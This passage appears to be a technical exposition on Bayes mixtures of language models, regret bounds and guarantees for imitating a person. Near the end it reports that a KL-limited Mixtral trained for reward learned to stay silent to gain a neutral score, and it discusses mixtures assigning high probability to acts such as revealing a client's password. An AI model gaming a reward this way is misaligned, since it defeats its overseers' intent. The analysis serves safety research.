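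However, the gap between perplexities of 24.5 and 21.9 is too large for an exact Bayes mixture. A uniform prior gives every expert at least one eighth of the weight that any other prior gives it, so using the uniform prior can add at most ln 8 = 2.08 nats to the loss on a block, or 0.002 nats per token. The reported gap is 0.112 nats per token, or 115 nats per block. If the weights carried over from one block to the next, the largest possible gap per token would be even smaller.

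So the program that produced these figures must have done something else. The paper's equations average the experts' next-token probabilities, which the bound would cover. But a figure caption describes mixing the experts' weighted outputs into a *hidden representation*, the numbers inside the network that later layers use to calculate probabilities. The bound doesn't cover this, because later layers can turn the average of two useful representations into a poor prediction. Another possible explanation is that the weights responded to evidence more slowly than under Bayes' rule, which would make the choice of prior matter for longer.

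### Separate language models as components

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) made each expert a complete language model. They used half of the training budget to train one network on all eight kinds of text, then made eight copies and trained each on a different kind. At test time, they averaged the copies' token probabilities using posterior weights.

The bound covers this design as the paper describes it. In each block, the ensemble's loss exceeds any expert's by at most the negative logarithm of that expert's prior weight. But the weighting method comes from the earlier paper, so the same doubt about the actual program applies.

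The prior weights can also be very small. Li and colleagues estimate them from 100 sequences of similar text, with a factor of $0.3^i$ for sequence i. As the formula is written, the first three sequences determine 97% of the prior. An expert that predicts those three badly starts with almost no weight, even if it predicts later text well. Dividing 1% of the prior equally among the eight experts would limit the excess loss to ln 800 = 6.7 nats per block, or 0.007 nats per token.

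When each expert had 1.3 billion parameters, the ensemble's perplexity was 13.0 on the kinds of text its experts had trained on, compared with 13.8 for the single expert with the most weight and 14.2 for an ordinary network with the same training budget. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the ensemble's perplexity was 16.3 and the ordinary network's was 18.4. Using the full ensemble means running eight models with 10.4 billion parameters in total.

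The saving of 0.06 nats per token over the single expert adds up to 61 nats per block. Starting each block with equal weights would add at most 2.08 nats to the loss, so changing experts between blocks seems worthwhile here. There was almost no such gain on Balsubramani's electricity and share-price data. Some of the saving may come from blending within blocks if the weights moved more slowly than Bayes' rule requires.

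The experts had to differ from one another. When Li and colleagues divided the same training text at random among eight copies, the ensemble's perplexity was 17.4, worse than the ordinary network's 14.2. Each copy had received less training than the ordinary network, and the copies were too similar for averaging to make up for it. Li and colleagues suspect that the copies made the same mistakes.

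In an ensemble of smaller models, removing the expert for a given kind of text also raised the average perplexity on that text from 17.2 to 26.6. The loss increased by 0.44 nats per token, or about 440 nats over 1,000 tokens, even though the original network had seen all eight kinds of text before the researchers copied it. Reweighting the seven remaining experts did not compensate for the missing one.

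Gururangan and colleagues also added eight experts trained on the unfamiliar kinds of text. Each new expert took at most an hour to train on eight graphics processors. For the smallest model, the average perplexity on this text fell from 21.4 to 16.0, which reduced the log loss by 0.29 nats per token. Changing the prior from uniform to the best available had reduced it by only 0.14 nats.

This suggests that, for imitating a person, adding a component trained on their own writing could help more than weighting general models better. But even the smallest training set for the new experts had about a million words, and one person may have written much less.

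Li and colleagues also averaged the eight models' parameters into a single network, so that only one model had to run. With posterior weights, this network had a perplexity of 13.4 on familiar kinds of text, almost as good as the ensemble's. With equal weights it had 18.0, worse than an ordinary network. When the models had no shared training before they specialised, perplexity rose into the thousands. The ln N bound does not apply to parameter averaging, because the new network's probabilities are not an average of the original networks' probabilities.

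*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) also starts from separately trained experts, but combines them into a single mixture-of-experts model. That model does the weighting inside the network, so the bound doesn't apply to it either.

### When one component is much better

The compressor *Nacrith* is closer to a textbook Bayes mixture. It combines SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model, with an n-gram model that learns from the file. It compresses enwik8 to 0.9389 bits per byte, well below PAQ8px and cmix. That figure excludes about 500 megabytes of model weights, five times the size of the original file, whereas PAQ8px and cmix need no pretrained model.

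The language model had probably also seen these Wikipedia articles in training. A fairer test used a British government report published a year after the model's release. *Nacrith* compressed the report from 334 kilobytes to 30. cmix compressed it to 48 kilobytes, and FineZip, another compressor, compressed it to 41 using the same language model as *Nacrith*.

The paper measured how much each part of the system contributes by adding the parts one at a time. On the first megabyte of enwik8, the results were:

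| System | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 1.817 |
| With finer rounding of probabilities | 1.300 |
| With a correction for tokens the model over- or underpredicts | 1.285 |
| With the n-gram model and a rule for skipping the language model | 0.897 |
| Full system | 0.896 |

The improvement from finer rounding shows how much a large probability floor can increase the loss. The original coder divided the probability range into 65,536 units and had to assign at least one to each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. This is like setting ε = 0.75 in the floor formula of the previous section, which can add 2 bits to the loss on every token. With 16.8 million units, the added loss is about 0.004 bits.

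The mixer contributed almost nothing because the language model predicted so much better overall that its weight reached nearly 1 within a few dozen tokens. The n-gram model's weight eventually fell below $10^{-300}$. A Bayes mixture should behave this way when one component has a much lower total loss.

The n-gram model helped only through the skipping rule. When its prediction has an entropy below 1.5 bits, which means that most of the probability is on a few tokens, the program uses that prediction alone and doesn't run the language model. Adding the n-gram model with this rule saved 0.388 bits per byte, or about 48 kilobytes per megabyte of text. It also saved time, since the program skips the language model for 30% to 70% of tokens on highly compressible text.

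The skipping rule worked well on the tested files, but no regret bound covers it, so nothing limits its total loss on other files. If the n-gram model is confidently wrong and gives the correct token probability 0.01 when the language model would have given it 0.5, the program loses an extra 3.9 nats, and this can happen any number of times.

The abstention trick for models added late would give a version with a guarantee. Whenever the n-gram model is not confident, the program would replace that model's prediction with the mixture's, so the n-gram model's weight would change only on tokens where it is confident. If it predicts those tokens better than the language model does, it gains weight. With starting weights of 0.15 for the n-gram model and 0.85 for the language model, the mixture's total loss on those tokens would be at most −ln 0.15 = 1.9 nats above the n-gram model's. Its loss on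 the whole file would be at most 0.16 nats above the language model's. The program would be slower, because it would have to run the language model on every token.

*StateSMix* (Tacconelli, 2026), a second compressor from the same developer, trains a small neural network from scratch on the file and uses n-gram tables to raise the network's scores for tokens that have previously followed the same context. This multiplies those tokens' probabilities and then rescales the distribution, instead of averaging two predictions. On a three-megabyte test file, the n-gram tables made the compressed file 3.7% smaller than the network alone did. The compressed file needs no separate model, but *StateSMix* uses 2.13 bits per byte on the full enwik8, more than twice as many as *Nacrith*.

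The ln N bound doesn't cover this method. If the same 31 tokens have occurred once before, the standard setting multiplies the odds of the token that followed them by about 1,000. If the network had given that token probability 0.001, its probability rises to about one half, which halves the probability of every other token. If a different token follows, the loss is 0.69 nats higher than it would have been, and there is no fixed limit on how often this can happen.

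### Regret on four small language models

Balsubramani measured regret directly, using four language models as components: GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Their average losses on 50,000 tokens of ordinary text ranged from 4.22 nats per token for the smallest Pythia model to 3.15 for the largest. The learner's total loss was 13.9 nats higher than the largest model's, a gap ten times the bound of ln 4 = 1.39 nats.

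This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two figures measure different losses. Balsubramani's analysis uses the weighted average of the components' losses, while the bound applies to the log loss of their averaged probabilities:

$$\sum_i w_i\big(-\ln p_i(x)\big) \;\ge\; -\ln \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x).$$

The left side is the average loss of the forecaster in the previous section, who draws one model for each token and announces its prediction. The difference between the two sides adds up as long as several models have substantial weight.

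Balsubramani's method starts with a learning rate of η = 1, as in Bayes' rule, and lowers η as the models' disagreements accumulate, so the weaker models keep more weight for longer. Under Bayes' rule, the largest Pythia model's average advantage of 0.49 nats per token over GPT-2 would make the odds in its favour about 18,000 to 1 after 20 tokens.

The practical difference from a Bayes mixture is tiny, since 13.9 nats over 50,000 tokens is less than 0.0003 nats per token. As with *Nacrith*, the learner quickly found the best model and then did almost exactly as well as that model.

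Balsubramani also reports that a fixed, equal blend of the four models had a loss of 2.47 nats per token, 0.68 less than the best model. If correct, this gain would be unusually large. In the test by Gururangan and colleagues, equal weights reduced the loss by about 0.06 nats per token compared with the best single expert.

The figure may be unreliable because GPT-2 and Pythia divide text into different tokens, and the paper doesn't explain how it matched their losses. If it paired the models' tokens by position, the blend averaged probabilities for different pieces of text, so the result is not the loss of any real predictor.

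Such a mismatch can make blending appear to reduce the loss when it doesn't. Suppose a model's losses alternate between 0.1 and 4 nats, for an average of 2.05. Blending the model with an identical copy leaves that average unchanged. But if the copy's losses are shifted by one token, a probability of 0.905 is always paired with one of 0.018. These average 0.46, so the blend's loss appears to be only 0.77 nats per token.

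This problem affects the regret of 13.9 nats less, because the largest Pythia model would soon have nearly all the weight anyway. Repeating the calculation with only the three Pythia models, which share a tokenizer, would show how much of the blend's gain is real.

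## From a loss bound to a guarantee about imitating a person

The tests in the previous section measured how well mixtures predict text. An imitator also acts on its predictions, so we need to know how closely its behaviour would match the person's. When the person's true distribution is in the pool, the ln N bound implies a much stronger guarantee that the imitator can do whatever the person does than that it will do nothing else.

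### Averaging the bound over a person's texts

Let P be the person's true distribution over texts, ξ an equally weighted Bayes mixture of N components, and $p_i$ one of those components. On every text, the mixture's loss is at most ln N above component i's. To get KL divergences, subtract from both losses the loss that P itself would have on the same text, then average over the texts the person writes:

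$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \xi) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, p_i) + \ln N .$$

As before, the ln N term doesn't depend on the length of the text.

Now suppose the person's distribution is in the pool, and take it as component i. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_i)$ is zero and the total is at most ln N. If the text consists of n documents, this total is the sum of the expected KL divergences for the individual documents, each predicted from the ones before it. The average per document is therefore at most (ln N)/n, even if the documents depend on one another. (If the person's distribution is missing from the pool, the bound also includes the best component's own KL divergence, which more data cannot reduce.)

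With $N = 1{,}000$ components and $n = 34{,}500$ documents, the average is 0.0002 nats per document. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is then at most $\sqrt{(\ln N)/(2n)} = \sqrt{0.0002/2} = 0.01$.

Someone who writes 20 emails a day would need almost five years to write 34,500 emails. A pool of eight components needs about 10,400 documents for the same accuracy, and a pool of 1,000 needs only 345 if a distance of 0.1 is good enough. The numbers are large because the bound has to cover components that differ only slightly from the person. But a component loses nearly all its weight within one email if its loss is 0.5 nats per token higher than that of the person's own distribution.

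These distances apply to whole documents. If 95% of the person's replies would satisfy a client and the distance is 0.01, at least 94% of the imitator's replies would too. More generally, *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) points out that the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 can drop by at most the total variation distance. Adding up errors token by token would give a much weaker result. If the predictions for 1,000 tokens were each off by 0.01, the errors would add up to 10, which is a useless bound because the distance never exceeds 1.

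### Choosing a single component by its log loss

A developer may prefer to keep only the component with the lowest total loss on the person's documents. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a guarantee for this that also doesn't depend on the length of the documents. It uses the *squared Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of probabilities:

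$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2 .$$

The squared Hellinger distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never produce the same text. For the person who says yes with probability 0.9 and the model that predicts 0.6, it is 0.130, which lies between the squared total variation distance, 0.09, and the KL divergence, 0.226. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that the three quantities always come in this order.

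Suppose the person's distribution is one of N components, and the developer has n independent documents. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the component with the lowest total log loss satisfies

$$D^2(P, \hat p) \;\le\; \frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n} .$$

The proof uses $\sqrt{p(x)/P(x)}$, where p is a component and x is a document that the person wrote. Its average over the person's documents is $\sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,p(x)}$, which equals $1 - D^2/2$. For n independent documents, the product of these square roots has average $(1 - D^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. Component p can have a total loss as low as that of the person's own distribution only if this product reaches 1. A non-negative quantity with average a reaches 1 with probability at most a, so the chance that p has a loss this low is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$. If $D^2$ is above the bound, this chance is less than δ/N. There are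 at most N such components, so the chance that any of them has a loss this low is at most δ.

The bound doesn't depend on document length because the proof treats each document as one observation. A document's total log loss depends only on the probability assigned to the document as a whole, however many tokens it has.

The bound can still depend on length through N. If a designer allowed a different choice among eight models at each of 1,000 positions, N would be $8^{1000}$, and ln N would rise from 2.08 to 2,079. Foster and colleagues therefore distinguish models that share their parameters across positions, as language models do, from models that don't.

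For 1,000 components and δ = 0.05, keeping the total variation distance below 0.01 takes about 198,000 documents. That is almost six times the figure for the mixture, but this guarantee covers a single final choice with 95% confidence, while the mixture's covers an average over all n predictions.

The older theory of imitation was more pessimistic. Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the person encounters. Over H steps, its chance of making at least one mistake can be as high as Hε. If it never recovers, it may do badly on all the remaining steps, so the total loss of reward can grow like H²ε. The bound on whole documents avoids this. For a person who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues show that the expected loss of reward is at most $4D^2$ times the largest possible total reward, which is about 0.2% of that maximum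 with 1,000 components and 34,500 recorded episodes. The guarantee is weaker for a person who acts partly at random, because the loss can be proportional to D instead of $D^2$.

They tested this by training neural networks to imitate other networks with the same architecture, so that the imitator could in principle match its demonstrator exactly. The imitator's shortfall did not grow significantly with episode length on a simulated walking robot or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow on a task of closing open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex network, which corresponds to a larger N.

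### Why a mixture can do better in KL divergence

The guarantee for a single component uses Hellinger distance because the component's KL divergence can be much larger. Suppose two components agree on everything except complaint letters, which make up one in a thousand of the person's documents. After 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that the person has not yet written one, and in that case a developer choosing between the components can only guess. If the wrong component's loss is 0.5 nats per token higher on complaint letters, a 1,000-token letter adds 500 nats. Averaged over all documents, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats per document, and it doubles if the letters are twice as long. The squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.002, however long the letters are.

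An equally weighted mixture of the two components has at most ln 2 extra loss on a complaint letter, so its KL divergence is at most 0.0007 nats per document. Xu and colleagues prove that, for some pools, every method that must pick one component has an expected KL divergence that grows in proportion to length. This result doesn't apply to a Bayes mixture, because a mixture keeps several components in use. So even when the person's distribution is in the pool, mixing limits the extra loss on rare kinds of document that the data have not yet covered.

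### A minimum for every act, but no matching maximum

Dominance applies to events as well as to single texts. For any event E, such as "the reply contains an apology",

$$\xi(E) \;\ge\; \frac{P(E)}{N} .$$

If the person would apologise with probability 0.5, a mixture of 1,000 components gives an apology a probability of at least 0.0005 before any data are observed. The imitator can therefore do anything the person might do.

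There is no such limit on how many times more likely the mixture can be than the person to do something. Suppose the person would never reveal a client's password, but the other 999 components would always do so in a certain situation. Before seeing any data, the mixture reveals it with probability 1 − 1/N, or 99.9%. The KL divergence from the person to the mixture is then ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, the most the theorem allows.

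The person's documents do reduce this risk on average. If the person never commits an act and the mixture gives it probability q, the KL divergence from the person to the mixture is at least −ln(1 − q), which is at least q. So with N components, the average probability of the act over n documents is at most (ln N)/n, or about 1 in 5,000 for 1,000 components and 34,500 documents. If the imitator drafts each document before the person writes the real one, the expected number of drafts that contain the act is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however many documents there are.

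But the bound doesn't guarantee that this risk is spread evenly. Suppose the 999 components agree with the person on 34,500 routine documents, and the situation that makes them reveal the password first arises in the next one. All the weights are still equal, so the imitator reveals it with probability 99.9%, and the whole 6.9 nats of permitted error falls on that document. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a natural consequence of honest Bayesian reasoning. In a new situation, the imitator has too little evidence to rule out many acts that the demonstrator would never commit, so it has to give them some probability.

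A small average divergence also does little to rule out rare disasters. With a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats, an act that the person would commit one time in a billion can have a probability of about 1 in 5,000, which is 200,000 times higher. In their earlier paper on online imitation, Cohen and colleagues argue that this should worry us far more than a rise from 1% to 2% in the probability of something ordinary. People tolerate events with a one-in-ten chance, but they keep the probability of most devastating events below 1%. A guarantee about a score between 0 and 1 doesn't capture this difference, because such a score limits how bad the worst outcome can be.

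The missing maximum matters even more if another system searches for acts that the mixture doesn't rule out. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while limiting its KL divergence from an imitator of people. Cohen and colleagues give a simple example in which the model and the person can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator while the KL divergence from the model to the person is infinite.

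They also tested such training on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The trained model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student replied cheerfully. Its total KL divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others. The model learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, a safe score. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the original Mixtral also predicted silence. A limit of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student even that often. Ordinary sampling would rarely produce this behaviour, so the experiment is mainly a warning against using an imitator as a safety limit for a stronger optimiser.

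### Situations that the imitator creates

An imitator's early mistakes can lead to situations that the person would never have reached. The bounds on whole documents already allow for this if each document covers the entire interaction. For a negotiation by email, the document would include the client's replies. Given the same history, the client replies in the same way whoever wrote the earlier messages, so the probabilities of the client's replies cancel in the ratio P(x)/ξ(x), and only the negotiator's own messages contribute to the KL divergence. A total variation distance of 0.01 between whole negotiations therefore includes everything that follows from the imitator's mistakes.

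The KL divergence for a whole text is a sum of one term per step, as in the derivation of Solomonoff's bound. Each term in this chain rule, which Xu and colleagues also use, is an average over histories that the person produces. Once the imitator has insulted a client, it may be in a situation about which there are no data, and it can then behave in any way. The guarantee only makes it unlikely that the imitator reaches such a situation.

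This reasoning fails if the imitator works in a different environment from the one where the person was recorded. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, give the example of a car that learned to drive only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. If the new situations don't overlap with the recorded ones, even unlimited recordings don't determine what the person would do. Their method selects some of the models that fit all the recordings and stops the imitator as soon as those models disagree about the next action. To select them, it needs examples of situations the person meets in the new environment, but not of what the person does there.

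A more direct solution is to let the imitator act and ask the person what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The regret bound holds on any sequence, so it also holds when the imitator's own choices determine what comes next. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distances between the person's true probabilities and the learner's predictions add up to at most

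$$\ln N + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

over all the situations together. The ln N term is the log-loss regret, for which *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) cites Vovk's aggregating algorithm. For 1,000 components and δ = 0.05, the total is 12.9. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 in total variation adds more than 0.01, so there can be fewer than 1,290 of them, however long the imitator runs. The price is that the person has to answer in every situation.

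Asking the person has another advantage if the recordings contain slips that the learner should not copy. If the person slips at random in 1% of steps, only about one in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 steps is free of slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner who has only recordings may need an amount of data that grows exponentially with their length to perform as well as the person would without slips, even if it knows how often the slips occur and what they look like. If the learner can also ask the person what to do in the situations it reaches itself, the amount grows only with the square of the length. The guarantees above that don't depend on length still hold, but they are about imitating the person as recorded, including the slips.

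### One continuing life

Foster and colleagues assume that the learner has many separate episodes, each starting afresh. According to Cohen and colleagues, all formal work on imitation before their 2022 paper made an assumption of this kind. They compare a driver who gets a new car after every crash with one who has only one car. The sales representative in their email example is like the driver with only one car.

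Small risks also add up in a life of this kind. If each email independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing a disastrous remark, the chance of at least one in 10,000 emails is 86%. A disaster in one of many separate episodes spoils only that episode, but in a continuing life the first may change everything afterwards. Cohen and colleagues point out that an imitator may therefore cause a very different course of events even if its errors shrink towards zero, so the errors have to be small over its whole lifetime.

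The earlier bounds are nearly useless if we treat the whole life as a single episode. The KL divergence from the person's life to the imitator's is still at most ln N, but with n = 1, averaging over episodes doesn't reduce it. For 1,000 components, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by 1.86, though that distance can never exceed 1. Dominance gives a bound of 1 − 1/N, or 0.999, which is hardly better. The bound on Hellinger distance is far above its maximum of 2.

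A better guarantee is possible if the person acts for some time before the imitator takes over. Let w be the posterior weight of the person's true component at the handover. If the imitator samples its whole future from the mixture, it follows the true component with probability w. The distance between the imitator's future and the person's is therefore at most 1 − w. If w is 0.999, the distance is at most 0.001 over the imitator's whole future, including in situations that its own actions create.

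But w may never get that high, because components that have made the same predictions as the true one so far keep their share of the weight, and more routine data won't separate them. This does little harm when the data are separate episodes from a fixed distribution. A kind of situation that has not come up in 34,500 episodes is probably rare, so it is unlikely to come up in the next one. The same reasoning doesn't hold for a single life, where a new job or a serious illness can fill the following year with situations that never came up in the first ten.

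After the handover, the person's choices no longer provide evidence about which component is right, so the weights stop changing. Cohen and colleagues get their guarantee for a continuing life by having the imitator ask for help when plausible components disagree.

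## When no component predicts the person well

Most of the guarantees in the previous section assume that the person's distribution is in the pool. If it is missing, the bound on the mixture's KL divergence is ln N plus the KL divergence of the component closest to the person. This second term, the *approximation gap*, usually grows with every token, while ln N stays the same.

With 1,000 components, ln N is 6.9 nats. Suppose the best component's loss is 0.01 nats per token above that of the person's own distribution, a difference of about 1% in perplexity. The total gap then exceeds 6.9 nats after 691 tokens and reaches 10,000 nats after a million. Going from a thousand components to a million adds only another 6.9 nats to the bound, and a new component that is 0.01 nats per token better than the previous best makes up for this within 700 tokens.

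The effect of such a gap on an imitator depends on where the gap comes from. Suppose every token contributes equally, as if each were a fair coin flip and the component gave one side probability 0.57. Over a 1,000-token email, the KL divergence is then 10 nats and the total variation distance is 0.97, so someone who knew what to count could nearly always tell the imitator's emails from the person's. Now suppose the component is exact except in its replies to 1% of messages, where it loses an extra nat per token. The average is again 10 nats per email, but the total variation distance is at most 0.01.

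### Measured loss does not reveal the gap

A developer can measure only the sum of the person's entropy and a component's KL divergence. Comparing two components therefore shows which one is closer to the person, but not how close either is.

Measurements can prove that a gap is large. If a new predictor has a lower loss than the old ones, the old gap was at least as large as the improvement. When Gururangan and colleagues added experts trained on unfamiliar kinds of text, the loss fell by 0.29 nats per token, so the original experts' gap was at least that large.

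Proving that a gap is small would require knowing the entropy of the person's writing, and estimates vary widely even for English in general. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a language model's loss of 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character. Claude Shannon got the same estimate from people's guesses in 1951. But a model's loss is an upper limit on the entropy, because it includes the model's KL divergence. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the entropy without a language model, from how often each character follows each recurring string, and reports 0.77 bits per character for human prose with capitals and punctuation removed.

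The true value may be much lower. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss per character changes as a model sees more of the preceding text. On web pages, it was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. They write that this is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. So some of what looks random in a short excerpt can be predicted from a longer history, and a model that cannot use this history has a gap that no test on short excerpts would show. Poems had a higher loss than web pages, and their loss did seem to level off, so an average for English is a poor guide to one person's emails.

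Another approach is to extrapolate from models of different sizes. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, fit the formula

$$L(M) = E + A\,M^{-\eta}$$

to the losses of 77 public language models and 98 small character-level ones, where M is the number of parameters and η here is just a fitted exponent. The constant E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model. Their central estimate for recent web text is 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334 nats. They call the uncertainty about this number the most important limitation of their results. At 4.5 bytes per token, the range is 0.33 nats per token wide, which is 33 times the gap in the example above. Over a million tokens, the uncertainty amounts to 330,000 nats.

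### Calibration and disagreement do not reveal it either

A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives probability 70% happen 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated while ignoring the context, by always giving each token its overall frequency. Similarly, suppose a person accepts every weekday invitation and declines every weekend one. If invitations fall equally on all seven days, a model that always predicts acceptance with probability 5/7 is perfectly calibrated. Its average loss is 0.60 nats per invitation, which equals the expected loss under its own probabilities. The day of the week fully determines the person's choices, so all of this loss is gap.

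A developer might instead look at how much the components disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the average component's excess loss into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{average excess loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{blend}}}_{\text{visible}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_{\text{blend}} - E}_{\text{invisible}} .$$

Here $\bar L$ is the components' average loss and $L_{\text{blend}}$ is the loss of an equal blend of them. The visible part is how much blending reduces the loss, $\bar L - L_{\text{blend}}$, which is zero if the components always agree. The invisible part includes every error that the components share. Only the visible part can be measured without knowing $E$.

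They found that both parts shrink as models grow, but the visible part shrinks more slowly. If this continues, disagreement will make up a growing share of the total error, though the size of that share depends on E, whose value is uncertain.

The way a developer builds the pool also affects how much its components disagree. The method that takes the least compute is to copy one partly trained model and continue training each copy separately. A formula that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to their experiments predicts that copies that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than models trained separately from the start. If they separate with a tenth of the training left, the predicted reduction is about 82%. Small add-on modules trained on top of a shared model, called LoRA adapters, reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The adapters in a pool for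 one person could therefore agree closely even if the pool has a large gap.

### A lower loss with worse samples

Even if we knew every component's KL divergence exactly, the one with the smallest could be the worse imitator. Suppose each of a person's documents consists of 1,000 fair coin flips, and the pool has two components:

- Model A is exact, except that if a document opens with seven zeros, it gives a one probability 0.999999 on every later flip.
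- Model B gives a one probability 0.6 on every flip.

About one document in 128 opens with seven zeros. In such a document, about half of the remaining 993 flips come up zero, and each zero adds 13.8 nats to Model A's loss. Model A's excess loss averages 6.21 nats per flip, or about 6,170 nats for the document. Averaged over all documents, the excess is 6,170/128, or about 48 nats per document.

Model B's excess loss is only 0.0204 nats per flip, but it occurs on every flip of every document and adds up to 20 nats. By log loss, B is clearly the better model.

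The ranking reverses when we compare samples. Model A's documents have exactly the right distribution unless they open with seven zeros, so its total variation distance from the person is at most 1/128, or about 0.008. Model B's documents contain about 600 ones, while the person's contain about 500, and these counts typically vary by about 16. Anyone who counts the ones can tell the two apart almost every time, and Model B's total variation distance from the person is above 0.99.

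A's lead over B grows by about 20 nats with each ordinary document, so A usually has nearly all the posterior weight after a single document. A then loses more than 6,000 nats relative to B on the first document with seven opening zeros, which typically appears in the first few hundred. In the long run, B gains an average of 28 nats per document on A. After 1,000 documents, there is about a 95% chance that B has nearly all the weight, in which case the mixture writes documents with 600 ones.

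Log loss ranks the models this way because it depends on how small a probability the model assigned, even in situations that rarely arise, whereas total variation depends only on how often the distributions differ. Someone who could not tolerate one bizarre document in 128 might reasonably prefer B, whose documents are all slightly wrong in the same harmless way. But log loss does not measure harm either, so it would rank the models in the same order if A's rare documents were harmless and B's extra ones were serious mistakes.

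### Errors that grow with the length of the text

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how bad this problem can get. They consider a learner that chooses one model from a set that doesn't include the person, and compare the squared Hellinger distance of the chosen model with that of the best model in the set. For the model with the lowest log loss, the ratio between the two can be of order

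$$H \ln W ,$$

where H is the number of tokens in a text and W is the largest factor by which any model in the set understates the person's probability for a token. More data does not reduce this ratio. They also prove that, up to constant factors, it gets no worse than this if the learner adds a cross-validation step to guard against unlucky samples. If W has no limit, choosing by log loss can give a nearly useless model even though a good one is available.

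The problem can also arise with less extreme probabilities than in the coin example, where W is 500,000. Their proof uses one model that fails badly on a rare kind of prompt and another that makes a mild error on a common kind. With texts of 1,000 tokens and W = 10, the first model could fail on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each correct token probability 0.1. The second could fail on 23% of prompts, where it gives the correct first token probability 0.8 and makes no other mistakes. The average excess loss is 0.23 nats for the first model and 0.05 for the second, so the second scores better on log loss. Yet the second writes a wrong text 4.6% of the time, and the first at most 0.01% of the time.

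Replacing log loss with another loss for each token doesn't remove the dependence on length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that chooses a model by adding up losses token by token can end up with an error of order H times the best possible, even with unlimited data. But as they acknowledge, the best model in their construction has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$. For a 1,000-token text, a thousand times that is still far too small to matter. The result for log loss is more worrying in practice because it also holds for errors of a realistic size.

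Another method, the *ρ-estimator*, avoids the growth with length. It compares the models in pairs, using the probabilities they give to whole documents. For each document x, the comparison of model p with a rival q gives the score

$$\tau = \frac{1-\sqrt{r}}{1+\sqrt{r}}, \qquad r = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The score is close to −1 if p gave the document a much higher probability than q did, and close to +1 if p gave it a much lower one. The method adds up each model's scores against each rival over all documents, then chooses the model whose highest total is lowest.

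In effect, each document gets a vote of limited size. Out of 1,000 coin-flip documents, about 992 count for Model A and 8 against it. A document that adds 6,170 nats to A's loss still counts as only one vote, so the method selects A.

Rohatgi and colleagues consider the method impractical for neural networks in general, because training would have to search simultaneously for the best network and its strongest competitor, using probability ratios for whole texts. For a short list of models, however, the computation grows only with the square of the number of models. If a program already computes each component's total log probability for each document to update the posterior weights, the extra computation for eight components is trivial.

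The guarantee is weaker than the method's success in the coin example suggests. The proof shows only that the chosen model's squared Hellinger distance is at most 68 times the best model's, plus a term that shrinks as documents accumulate. Since it can never exceed 2 anyway, the bound is uninformative unless the best model's squared distance is below about 0.03. A gap of 0.01 nats per token, spread evenly over a 1,000-token email, already gives a squared distance of 1.83. A better selection rule helps only if some component is right about most documents.

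### From choosing a model to mixing

The limit on token-by-token methods doesn't apply to mixtures, because the proof assumes the learner must choose a model from the set. Rohatgi and colleagues impose this condition because otherwise a learner that knew the person's distribution could output that distribution.

The problem with log loss carries over to a Bayes mixture that runs for a long time. In the coin example, the mixture ends up putting nearly all its weight on B, so its excess loss is about 20 nats per document.

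Fixed weights for whole documents would do much better here. If the program chooses a component afresh for every document, taking A with probability 127/128 and B otherwise, the excess loss is only about 0.2 nats per document. These weights minimise the expected log loss, so stacking applied to whole documents would produce them. The total variation distance is then at most 0.016. Because B has some weight, the average penalty for a document with seven opening zeros is about 27 nats instead of 6,170, so A's rare failures no longer add much to the expected loss.

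But a mixture with fixed weights can have low loss and still produce bad samples. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) restates an argument by van den Oord and Dambre about a mixture that produces images from a good model 1% of the time and noise the other 99%. Its loss on any image is at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats above the good model's, while the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats even on tiny images. The mixture could therefore have lower log loss than nearly every other model. Updating the weights by Bayes' rule after a single real image would shift almost all the weight to the good model, since the noise model would give that image an extremely low probability.

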